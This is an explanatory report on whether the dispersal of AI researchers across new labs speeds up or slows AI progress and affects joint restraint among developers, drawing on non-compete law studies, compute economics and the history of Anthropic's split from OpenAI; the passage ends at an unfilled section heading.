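# Does the spread of AI researchers across many firms speed up or slow down AI, and what does it do to joint restraint?

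## What dispersal is and how it could change the pace of AI

Dispersal is the spread of experienced AI researchers across more firms. Its opposite is concentration, where the same people work for fewer firms. Since about 2024, many senior researchers have left OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other large developers to found or join young companies, and a fair number have since moved back. Dispersal could speed up or slow down AI progress. It could also make it harder for developers to reach and keep an agreement to slow down together, if they wanted one.

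The effects of dispersal on the pace of AI and on joint restraint depend on three things that are easily confused: the number of firms doing AI research, the number of leading labs among them, and who holds the compute. A leading lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), so that rivals adjust their plans to it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run models. The number of firms can rise while the number of leading labs stays the same and the same few organisations still hold the compute.

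### How many new labs there are

Most of the attention has gone to what the press calls "neolabs", new research-led companies that often have no product yet and whose founders come from leading labs or universities. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 such labs that had started within two years and had together raised $23 billion. Under 35 per cent had a commercial offering. Only slightly more than half had published code, which was often a research demonstration.

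Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion. It has some reason to define the category broadly, since it holds stakes in several of the labs, including World Labs and Periodic Labs, and ends its analysis by inviting founders of new labs to get in touch. But differing definitions probably explain more of the gap with The Economist's figures than self-interest does. Radical Ventures refers to a three-year period, while The Economist used two years, and it attributes only $15 billion to labs that pursue general intelligence.

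One company can change these totals substantially. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who writes for the news site GeekWire, listed only labs worth more than $1 billion that had nothing to sell. He found twelve, which had raised over $29 billion in total, but more than half of that went to Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos that has raised $16.2 billion. He lists Safe Superintelligence, the lab of the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as having raised $3 billion. The Economist's figure is $8 billion because Nvidia later invested another $5 billion. That $8 billion and Prometheus's $16.2 billion together exceed The Economist's total for all 29 labs, so its list cannot include both companies in full.

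Some widely quoted figures cover AI start-ups of every kind, not just new labs in the narrow sense. The data firm Dealroom put investment in AI start-ups founded since early 2025 at $18.8 billion for 2026 so far, according to in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), a Greek report from early May. Another such figure is the 112 former DeepMind employees who have launched a company since the second quarter of 2025, which Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, took from the data firm Evertrace. For new labs alone, researchers and investors said only "dozens" in a Wall Street Journal report, which ran as Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise count.

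Some famous departures don't count as dispersal because they move researchers between leading labs without spreading them across more firms. Huxiu's *谷歌AI天才接连离职* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Other departures send people to both established and new labs. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left xAI after SpaceX bought it, with Meta and the new lab Thinking Machines both hiring. Some founders also return to established companies. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* lists co-founders of Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence who have gone to OpenAI or Meta. Counts of newly founded companies don't include these moves, so they overstate how far researchers have dispersed.

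### What a researcher can take along

AI progress needs people, ideas and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data to this list and separates the compute used for experiments, for training and for running models. It also explains that the mix matters because a shortage of one input can hold up everything else if the other inputs cannot replace it.

A researcher who resigns takes knowledge of which experiments failed, which techniques still work at large scale, and what the old employer thought promising but never pursued. Elise Stern of Eurazeo, an investment firm that backed one of the new labs, called this view of what works at scale "unique", according to in.gr. The chips stay with the employer, which controls them even while the researcher works there. Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Huxiu, said Google had moved computing resources from one of Shazeer's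 projects to a DeepMind team shortly before he announced his exit.

How much is the know-how worth without the chips? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure something close to this. They model a lab's algorithmic progress as

rate of improvement = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, K its research compute and L its research labour. θ is a scaling constant, φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ is a penalty for working in parallel. The function F contains the quantity they estimate, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a lab can make up for less compute with more labour. Above 1, people can largely replace chips. At 0, extra people add nothing unless extra compute comes with them.

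Data on wages, headcounts and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give two opposite estimates of the elasticity, depending on how K is measured. The estimate is 2.58 when K is raw compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when K is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that the lab can afford. The estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that a single full-size experiment became more expensive.

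This evidence is thin. It rests on 27 observations, and because the labs do not publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. They say the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. If 2.58 is right, a small team of researchers who leave a lab can make a lot of progress with good judgement and careful experiments that use little compute, but if zero is right, they can't put their know-how to use until somebody pays for a cluster.

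New labs mostly act as though they need a computing cluster. Radical Ventures writes that compute typically takes well over half of a new lab's spending, and that guaranteed access to chips over several years is now scarcer than money. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI*, investors have responded with "compute-first" start-ups, which promise a team thousands of current Nvidia chips from the outset. Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve companies on Etzioni's list. So although researchers have spread across dozens of firms, many of those firms depend on Nvidia for both hardware and capital.

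### Four channels

When firms do not share results, several of them can end up solving the same problem separately, and this duplication slows progress. For example, a new lab that wants to train a general-purpose model has to rebuild data pipelines and training software that its founders already helped build at their last employer. A lab duplicates less work if its research plan differs from those of other labs.

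Spillover, in which one firm uses knowledge gained in another, has the opposite effect. Hiring is one of its main routes. Founders take knowledge with them when they leave a firm, and those who return bring some back. NEA, another venture capital firm, claims that rivals have replicated every advance in model architecture of the last three years. NEA has invested in new labs and stands to gain if the leaders' advantages are short-lived, so "every" may be an overstatement. Replication is also ambiguous evidence, because the second firm saves time if it learns the method from the first but duplicates much of the effort if it has to work the method out again from hints.

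Dispersal may also widen the range of approaches. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train mainly to predict text. Radical Ventures lists new labs pursuing other approaches: world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions; models that keep learning after release; systems that learn by trial and error in simulators; and models that produce whole blocks of text at once. Investors say that large labs neglect such work. According to dev.ua, one investor said that whole research areas lose priority because "they are not winning the race in the short term".

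Whether dispersal speeds up or slows down AI depends on whether LLMs are the fastest route to better AI. If they are, every good researcher who leaves them for something else slows AI down. If LLMs are heading for a limit, a wider search brings the next advance sooner. For illustration, if each of ten alternatives had an independent 5 per cent chance of overtaking LLMs, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The independence assumption is weak, though. Etzioni observes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford produced the founders of nearly every company on his list, and people with the same training may well share the same blind spots. A single large lab could also pursue ten alternatives if its managers wanted to.

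The remaining channel is racing, in which a firm develops faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose to if it had no rivals. Racing speeds up what the leading labs are already doing, but it may do less for progress in the longer run. Stern told CNBC that a firm in a race narrows its field of view, as Rzeczpospolita reports. Labs that fear their rivals also have reason to publish less, which reduces spillover and leads to more duplicated work. Only a rival within reach of the frontier creates this pressure, though. Flapping Airplanes, a new lab that trains models on less data, had 11 employees when it raised $180 million in January 2026 and gave OpenAI little reason to hurry.

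### One lab of 1,000 or ten of 100

A made-up example illustrates the sizes involved. One lab of 1,000 researchers splits into ten labs of 100. The example ignores compute and assumes that a lab's research rate is proportional to its staff to the power 0.5, so four times the people do twice the work.

The old lab's rate is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, and each new lab's rate is the square root of 100, which is 10. If the ten new labs share nothing, the frontier moves at 10/31.6, or 0.32 times the old pace. If they do different work and share it immediately, their rates add up to 100, or 3.2 times the old pace. A new lab matches the old one once it can use about 24 per cent of what the other nine produce (10 + 0.24 × 90 ≈ 31.6). An exponent other than one-half would change these figures.

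| Exponent on staff | Pace of the best lab, nothing shared | Pace of all ten, different work fully shared | Share of the others' work a lab must use to match the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 100% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an exponent of this kind, called the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. A value below 1 means that parallel research partly repeats itself, so doubling the effort less than doubles progress. Tadepalli also points out that the data identify this parameter only in combination with others, so the 0.5 is an assumption.

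The reason for the diminishing returns matters as much as their size. One possible reason is that large organisations waste effort because people wait for approvals, sit in meetings and unknowingly repeat each other's work. Splitting the lab would then remove some of the waste, and the 3.2 is at least conceivable. Another possible reason is that the field as a whole offers only so many promising problems at a time, so additional researchers tend to overlap with others' work, whoever employs them. In that case, ten labs that share everything would only match the old pace, and ten labs that share less would be slower. The equations in the two papers differ on this point. Whitfill and Wu apply the penalty to each firm's research separately, while Tadepalli applies it to all the research that moves the frontier. Neither paper was designed to study dispersal, and neither tests which version is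 right.

Actual departures are also much smaller than a ten-way split. On the 0.5 assumption, a lab of 1,000 that loses 100 people keeps 95 per cent of its pace. It may also replace them quickly. Tadepalli cites estimates that headcount at leading labs has grown by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. At that rate, a lab makes up a loss of one tenth in roughly six weeks.

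But the replacements may not be as good. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers always equal a strong one, because such models imply that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few exceptional people account for much of the progress, a headcount understates what a lab loses when one of them leaves. It also matters more where that person goes and how much compute they have there.

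The example also holds the number of researchers fixed, but new labs change it. Mint reports that Flapping Airplanes recruits people who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm. This adds researchers to the field now. But Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who has founded a new lab himself, expects fewer people to take academic posts and thinks it may become harder to train the next generation.

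### Why restraint depends on the number of leading labs

Coordinated restraint means that several developers slow down or limit development together. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first and called for more coordination between companies and governments. An additional 29 or 40 competitors might seem to make such coordination hopeless.

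That reading treats all firms as equal parties. An agreement to slow the frontier needs the firms that could otherwise push it forward. If three labs can do that, those three need to sign, and each worries mainly about the other two. A fourth firm that stays out does little damage as long as it cannot catch up. Most new labs are far from catching up. Radical Ventures puts the total funding of the frontier labs at nearly $400 billion, compared with $15 billion for new labs pursuing general intelligence. Fortune (2026) took Thinking Machines' loss of several researchers in January 2026 as a sign of how hard it is for young general-purpose labs to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

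The number of leading labs can also change for reasons largely unrelated to dispersal. Fortune notes that the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with those of the three leaders without drawing on the same pool of researchers. An agreement would have to include each such firm, whether or not American scientists changed jobs. Dispersal could even reduce the number of parties if a leading lab lost so many people that it fell behind.

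The number of firms still matters, because any of them might become a leading lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small groups of researchers, and investors in new labs cite them as proof that it can happen again. With today's methods, becoming a leading lab takes enormous amounts of compute, so whoever sells or finances the chips has a lot of influence over which firms can try. If a new method reached the frontier with a small fraction of that compute, dozens of firms could try without that backing, and an agreement among three or four large developers would have to take them into account.

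## Non-compete laws and what they show about researchers who change employers

Departures from AI labs make it hard to tell how job moves affect progress, because researchers tend to move when money is arriving or a new idea looks promising. If progress then speeds up, the moves may be a result of the boom and not its cause. Economists have avoided this problem in other industries by studying non-compete clauses, contract terms that bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. Courts and legislatures sometimes change whether employers can enforce these clauses, usually for reasons that have little to do with the state of the technology, and this changes how easily people can move.

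### Silicon Valley and Route 128

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century. Its code voids any contract that keeps a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, and in 1971 its courts stopped employers from avoiding this rule by choosing another state's law in the contract. Massachusetts, home of the older technology cluster along Route 128 near Boston, enforces the clauses broadly. In the 1990s AnnaLee Saxenian attributed much of Silicon Valley's success to engineers who changed jobs often and carried know-how between firms. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's law had caused this job-hopping, as Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) recount in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*.

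The comparison covers only two regions, and they differ in many ways besides this law. A fast-growing industry also creates job openings, so its workers will change employers more often even if their moves contribute nothing to its growth. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer later compared 20 large metropolitan areas and found more job changes among California's computer workers. But Marx and colleagues note that Fallick's team could not tell whether the law or the local culture was responsible.

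### Michigan's accidental reform

Michigan's repeal of its ban on non-compete clauses was closer to a controlled experiment. The state had banned the clauses since 1905. In March 1985 it passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute and, apparently by mistake, the ban with it. Marx and colleagues found no mention of non-competes as a motive in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. One lawyer who practised there at the time told them "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Less than two years later the legislature limited the clauses to a reasonable scope and length.

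The three researchers followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce the clauses. These inventors produced 372,908 patents between 1960 and 2006. The researchers counted a job change when two successive patents by the same inventor belonged to different companies. They then compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in the other states, which removes any trend the states had in common. Outside the car industry, Michigan inventors became 19.8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors elsewhere. Mobility in Michigan lagged behind the other states but did not fall in absolute terms.

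The effect was larger for specialists. For inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average, the rate of job changes fell by a further 12.4 per cent. A programmer who knows a common language can take a job in another industry without breaking a non-compete, but a speech-recognition scientist (the paper's example) will get most offers from competitors. People who know how to train frontier models are about as specialised as the speech scientist, so non-competes would probably restrict them more than they restrict most engineers.

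Specialists bound by a non-compete who still want to change employers may have to leave their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) used the same reform and found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry, and that those who switched earned less, probably because their old skills were worth less in the new job. Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?*, by Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, found that the ban raised mobility by 11 per cent and the wages of new hires by 4 per cent.

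So the law does affect how often people move, but the Michigan study doesn't help much in judging whether that affects innovation. Michigan's patenting kept pace with a weighted blend of comparison states for about ten years after the reform. It then fell behind, but California made up over a third of the blend and was booming at the time, so the gap may not be due to the reform.

### Patents across the states

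*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses many more changes in law. It covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1991 to 2014, when there were 73 changes in how easily employers could enforce a non-compete. About nine in ten came from court rulings. In Virginia in 2002, for example, a judge held that an employer who asks a current employee to sign a non-compete must offer more in return than letting them keep their job. Because a ruling like this starts with a dispute between one employer and one employee, it is unlikely to be a response to trends in the state's technology industry.

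The researchers scored each state every year on seven aspects of the law and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. They then compared 15 states, before and after each one's first change, with 11 states that never changed their law. The average first change moved the index by 0.08. Tightening the law by that much cut patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect grew over the following ten years. The estimates were negative for ten of the 15 states and close to zero for three more, so the average effect is not due to one unusual state.

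Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a firm that no longer fears losing staff may keep more of its inventions secret. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues looked at medicines and medical devices, where rivals can easily copy a product and firms patent almost everything. Patenting fell there too after non-compete rules were tightened, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.08). They also found that public companies were barely more likely to report valuable trade secrets after the change. The drop was larger for breakthrough patents than for ordinary ones, which makes it hard to argue that only worthless patents disappeared.

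States that tightened their laws might have lost patents only because inventors took their ideas to other states. To test this, the researchers compared fields of technology nationally, some of which happened to have many of their inventors in the states that tightened their laws. If inventors had only moved their ideas elsewhere, these fields would have done as well as the others, but they did worse. The estimates imply that the same tightening in every state would cut patenting by 23 per cent.

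Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reached a similar conclusion using a different record of the changes in law. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they put the fall in corporate patenting at about 14 per cent within five years. The fall was about 13 per cent in older fields of technology and 32 per cent in young ones, which include many areas of software and are closer to AI.

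But the two teams disagree on how much mobility changed. Reinmuth and Rockall report that the share of inventors changing employers fell by 31 per cent, while Johnson and colleagues estimate that moves fell by only 3.5 per cent (p = 0.055). Mobility is hard to measure partly because patent records show a move only when the inventor patents again at the new firm. If stricter enforcement reduces patenting, the data will show fewer moves even if people move as often as before. Johnson and colleagues simulated inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate and found that this effect accounted for about two thirds of the apparent decline.

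This matters when applying the results to AI. If a 3.5 per cent fall in moves caused a 16 per cent fall in patents, either each move is extremely valuable or something else also reduced patenting. Employees' motivation may be one such factor. The University of New Hampshire describes a study by a researcher named He, who found that inventions lose value when non-competes are enforced more strictly, especially inventions by early-career inventors and specialists. The researcher attributes this to employees having less reason to invest in their skills or pursue new ideas.

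There is also some direct evidence that people take knowledge with them when they change employers. After non-compete laws became stricter, patents that cite other American companies fell by more than patents that cite none. The evidence for this difference is weak over the full ten years (p = 0.29) and somewhat stronger over the first five (p = 0.07). Reinmuth and Rockall likewise found that firms began to cite their own patents more and other firms' patents less.

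### Paying for knowledge that can leave

The case for non-competes is that without them, firms invest less in research. A firm that pays for research also teaches its researchers what works, and they can take that knowledge to a rival. The firm then bears the cost while the rival can get part of the benefit, which economists call a hold-up problem.

Take a made-up example. An experiment costs $100 million. If the firm keeps the result to itself, it earns $150 million. If a researcher takes the result to a rival, the two firms compete and earn $60 million each. With a probability p of a leak, the first firm can expect to earn

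150 − 90p (in millions of dollars),

which covers the cost only if p is below about 0.56. At p = 0.6 the firm expects $96 million and drops the project. Yet even after a leak the two firms together would have earned $120 million, more than the experiment cost. A non-compete clause can rescue the project because it lowers p. The drawback is that the rival then has to pay for its own experiment or do without the result.

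Several studies find that firms invest more when they can hold on to their staff. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, found that a move from no enforcement of non-competes to average enforcement is associated with a 14 per cent increase in training, which employers tended to sponsor. Johnson and colleagues found that an average tightening of enforcement raised research spending at public companies by about 10 per cent, but patents within those companies fell by 27 per cent. This suggests that the knowledge they no longer received from outside was worth more than the extra investment.

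Conti (2014), in *Do non-competition agreements lead firms to pursue risky R&D projects?*, makes a case for enforcement. In American patent applications from 1990 to 2000, Conti found that firms in states with stricter enforcement took on riskier research, and their inventions were more likely to be either breakthroughs or failures. Conti reasons that leaks do the most damage to high-risk projects, so firms that can prevent leaks have more reason to try such projects.

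If the same is true of AI, easy departures might push large labs towards safe, incremental work. Investors who complain that those labs neglect unusual ideas would then be complaining about a problem their own start-ups help to cause. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against enforcement. Conti relied on legal changes in two states, Texas and Florida, and Johnson and colleagues found fewer breakthroughs after enforcement tightened. Breakthroughs also fell by more than ordinary patents, which is hard to reconcile with Conti's result. Johnson and colleagues point out that such studies are difficult to compare because they use different changes in law and different industries.

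### Learning by hiring in AI

Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for what a firm gains when a recruit brings know-how from an old employer. Researchers have tried to trace it among AI workers in two recent studies.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as AI-related if the job the person left matched one of 213 keywords. The top tenth of companies received 73 per cent of AI hires in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. By this measure, AI workers were gathering in fewer firms, though hiring outside AI was more concentrated, at around 83 per cent.

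Despite this concentration, the companies at the centre of AI hiring changed more often than those at the centre of hiring for other workers. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a measure that gives more weight to hires from firms that are themselves central, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, about 73 per cent of the AI core stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91 per cent of the core for other workers. Entry was still rare, with only 3.6 per cent of American companies outside the AI core moving into it in an average year, compared with 1.1 per cent for other workers.

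These results are of little use for judging the recent wave of departures. The data end in 2022 and cover only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and nearly all the new labs. A researcher who left Google for OpenAI disappears from the network. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American firms, which shows how many of these "AI workers" apply the technology rather than advance it. The outcome measured is also company value rather than research. A company that rose by one standard deviation in the ranking was worth about 2.3 per cent more the following year, but a company with good prospects attracts both investors and staff, so the hires may not have caused the gain.

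Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure how much the hiring firm benefits. For 3,502 American public companies between 2010 and 2023, they calculated how AI-intensive each company's recruits' former employers were. Companies that hired from more AI-intensive employers had higher sales, given their staff, capital and materials, but the contribution was only around 0.5 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in earlier research on ordinary IT workers. Wang and colleagues argue that AI spillovers are still two to three times larger relative to the number of workers involved, because AI workers made up only 0.2 per cent of the workforce and IT workers about 2 per cent.

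Wang and colleagues' main claim is that the gains come from hiring people from "flat" companies, which have few layers of management. But they measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, capping the levels at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. The measure therefore mostly picks out large companies, and the result may mean that people from large companies are the most useful to hire. That would make it less encouraging for new labs, which are mostly small and informal, than the main claim suggests.

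Their method for establishing cause and effect also has a problem. Because better companies may choose better recruits, it relies on differences in non-compete enforcement across the states that recruits come from. This works only if enforcement affects a company's sales through its AI hires alone. But Johnson and colleagues found that enforcement also changes research spending, patenting and the growth of new firms, with effects that cross state lines. The two AI studies are consistent with learning by hiring, but they don't show how much of that learning speeds up research.

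### The rules for AI researchers

The United States has no general federal ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission, the national competition regulator, announced one in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, as Johnson and colleagues note, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. This leaves the matter to the states, so most researchers at the large labs around San Francisco are free to join a rival the day after they resign.

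English courts, by contrast, enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain, who stayed on the payroll while they waited. Much of what a researcher knows about current AI methods will be out of date after a year. In November 2025, the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes.

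Where employers can't stop people from leaving, they can still sue over what those people take with them. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. The judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. Trade-secret law works much better against someone who copies source code or documents than against an engineer who remembers which experiments failed. Such knowledge is a large part of why rivals hire these engineers.

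### From patents to training runs

The research on non-competes supports the view that innovation is faster when people can change employers, but it doesn't show that having more employers makes innovation faster. A researcher who moves from one leading lab to another counts the same in these studies as one who starts a company, and the evidence on new companies is mixed. Johnson and colleagues found that tightening non-compete laws reduced patents by start-ups about twice as much as patents by other companies. Reinmuth and Rockall found little effect on the number of new businesses and attribute most of the lost patents to established ones.

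The studies also mostly describe small changes in states where employers could already enforce non-competes to some degree, whereas AI researchers in California already move between employers as freely as the law can make them. Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main estimate because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that they found no suitable comparison for it, although adding it back did not weaken the result. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to current levels of enforcement, and nobody has tested whether a field with very high turnover would gain from even more turnover.

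Compute also makes it harder to apply patent studies to AI. In most industries that patent heavily, inventors can apply their knowledge using equipment that the new employer already has or can readily buy. In AI, this depends on whether the new employer has enough chips. Results from patents therefore apply best to moves between leading labs, where the recruit can test an idea at full scale within weeks, and to research that needs little compute. They apply worst to a founder whose expertise is in very large training runs and whose company can't afford one. So the moves most likely to speed up AI in the way these studies describe often don't spread researchers over more firms.

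The need for compute may also weaken the case for non-competes. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement raised spending on research but had no effect on physical investment, which makes sense because employees cannot take buildings or machines with them when they leave. They cannot take a data centre either, so a lab whose lead depends on its chips has less to lose when people leave, and free movement should discourage it less from investing. Li and colleagues point out that Alphabet projected it would nearly double its capital spending in 2026. Its researchers could leave for rivals at any time. But Alphabet is only one company, and it might have spent more on research if it had been surer of keeping its staff.

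Free movement makes coordinated restraint harder. If a leading lab agreed to slow down, researchers who disagreed could leave for one that had not, and in California no non-compete clause could stop them. Their knowledge of frontier work could help a firm outside the agreement catch up sooner, if it had enough compute to use that knowledge. A one-year non-compete, like those reported in London, would delay this. An agreement that bound labs but not their researchers would have to cover every firm with enough compute to make those researchers worth hiring.

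## Anthropic's split from OpenAI, and proposals to merge laboratories

Few groups that leave a leading lab go on to build another, but Anthropic's founders did. They left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and in February 2024 their model Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests of AI capability. If the spread of researchers across firms speeds up AI by creating rivals at the frontier, the effect should be easiest to see in this case.

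### Who left and what they did next

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy, also left, as did the policy director Jack Clark, the researchers Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic with several other colleagues in 2021. Kaplan and McCandlish had worked out how predictably language models improve as developers add data and compute, so the group took a good part of OpenAI's knowledge about large-scale training with it.

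*OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023) attributes Anthropic's split from OpenAI to disagreements about how to develop and govern AI safely. Dario Amodei has given a similar account in interviews. He has said that the group that left expected models to keep improving with more compute and wanted safety work to be part of that from the start. He has also said that it made more sense to pursue this with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove them out.

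A press report quoted by Willison (2023) in *22nd November 2023* describes a less orderly break. Three people cited in the report said that a senior scientist and other researchers first asked OpenAI's board to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive, and left when that failed. If so, founding a rival was their second choice, and a different decision by the board might have kept them at OpenAI.

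Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it explained that it had not wanted to speed up the development of more capable AI, and that it began to offer Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022.

Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by a few months at most, and perhaps by less. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch their own within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI with a product it had chosen to hold back. OpenAI couldn't be sure that Anthropic was holding back or would continue to, so restraint that one lab practises in private may do little to slow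 the others. But the report doesn't show that ChatGPT would otherwise have come much later. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

Anthropic also needed far more compute than its founders could have paid for. Dastin and Dugar note that Google and Amazon both invested in it. Both companies also supplied it with computing power, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft. Amazon had no leading lab of its own, so the split let it use its data centres to support one.

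### Arguments about splitting a lab

In *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, someone asked whether such a split brings forward transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post begins with the usual argument that people who used to cooperate start racing each other, while safety researchers outside the two labs don't speed up to match.

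There are also arguments that a split slows AI down. It may make the two groups less productive than they were together, and it may end open publication sooner, which slows down everyone else.

Competition probably also helps with straightforward engineering, such as training a larger version of a known model, but it may leave less room for the chance discoveries that lead to new methods. A split would then bring transformative AI closer if developers only have to scale up existing methods, but could delay it if they still need a breakthrough.

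Other arguments concern safety more than speed. Labs may also compete on safety, because they expect regulation and want to attract researchers who care about safety. If a competing lab was bound to appear anyway, it may be better for people who take safety seriously to run it. The split would then only have made the rivalry start sooner.

### Publishing and safety after the split

OpenAI became more secretive. It described GPT-3's size and training in detail in 2020 but withheld these details for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's founding can't explain all of this change, because OpenAI had already written in its 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing.

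Secrecy doesn't seem to have held rivals back for long, either. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and revealed little about how it had trained them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, about four months later, and Google and Anthropic soon followed.

AI labs show some signs of competing on safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so rivalry was not the only motive. Written policies are also weak evidence of how much safety work a lab does, and none of this shows whether Anthropic and OpenAI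 together do more of it than an undivided OpenAI would have done.

### What happened at the frontier

There is more data on the pace of progress. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, combines scores from over 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

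In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the lead passed from one firm to another nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover between firms because a new model often overtook an older one from the same lab. The table counts days from 29 February 2024, when GPT-4 lost the lead, to 1 September 2026.

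| Firm | Models that took the lead | Days in the lead | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 668 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 23% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 4% |

Some of these leads are too narrow to mean much. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but each score had a margin of error of several points. In the June edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The September edition reverses their order, and that change alone shifts 84 days in the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic.

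Without Anthropic's models, the frontier on this index would have followed almost the same path. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest margin of the three over the previous best model, at 1.2 points, which is about one month of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI overtook it after twelve weeks. So if the split made AI advance much faster, it must have done so mostly by pressuring OpenAI and Google or giving them ideas to copy. The index can't show what those companies would have released with one fewer rival.

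Google would probably have become a serious rival to OpenAI even without the split, because it had its own chips and had owned DeepMind since before OpenAI existed. Its Gemini 1.5 Pro passed GPT-4's score in May 2024, eleven weeks after Claude 3 Opus did. Competition from Anthropic may have pushed Google to move faster, in which case the split brought the rivalry forward.

### Why progress sped up

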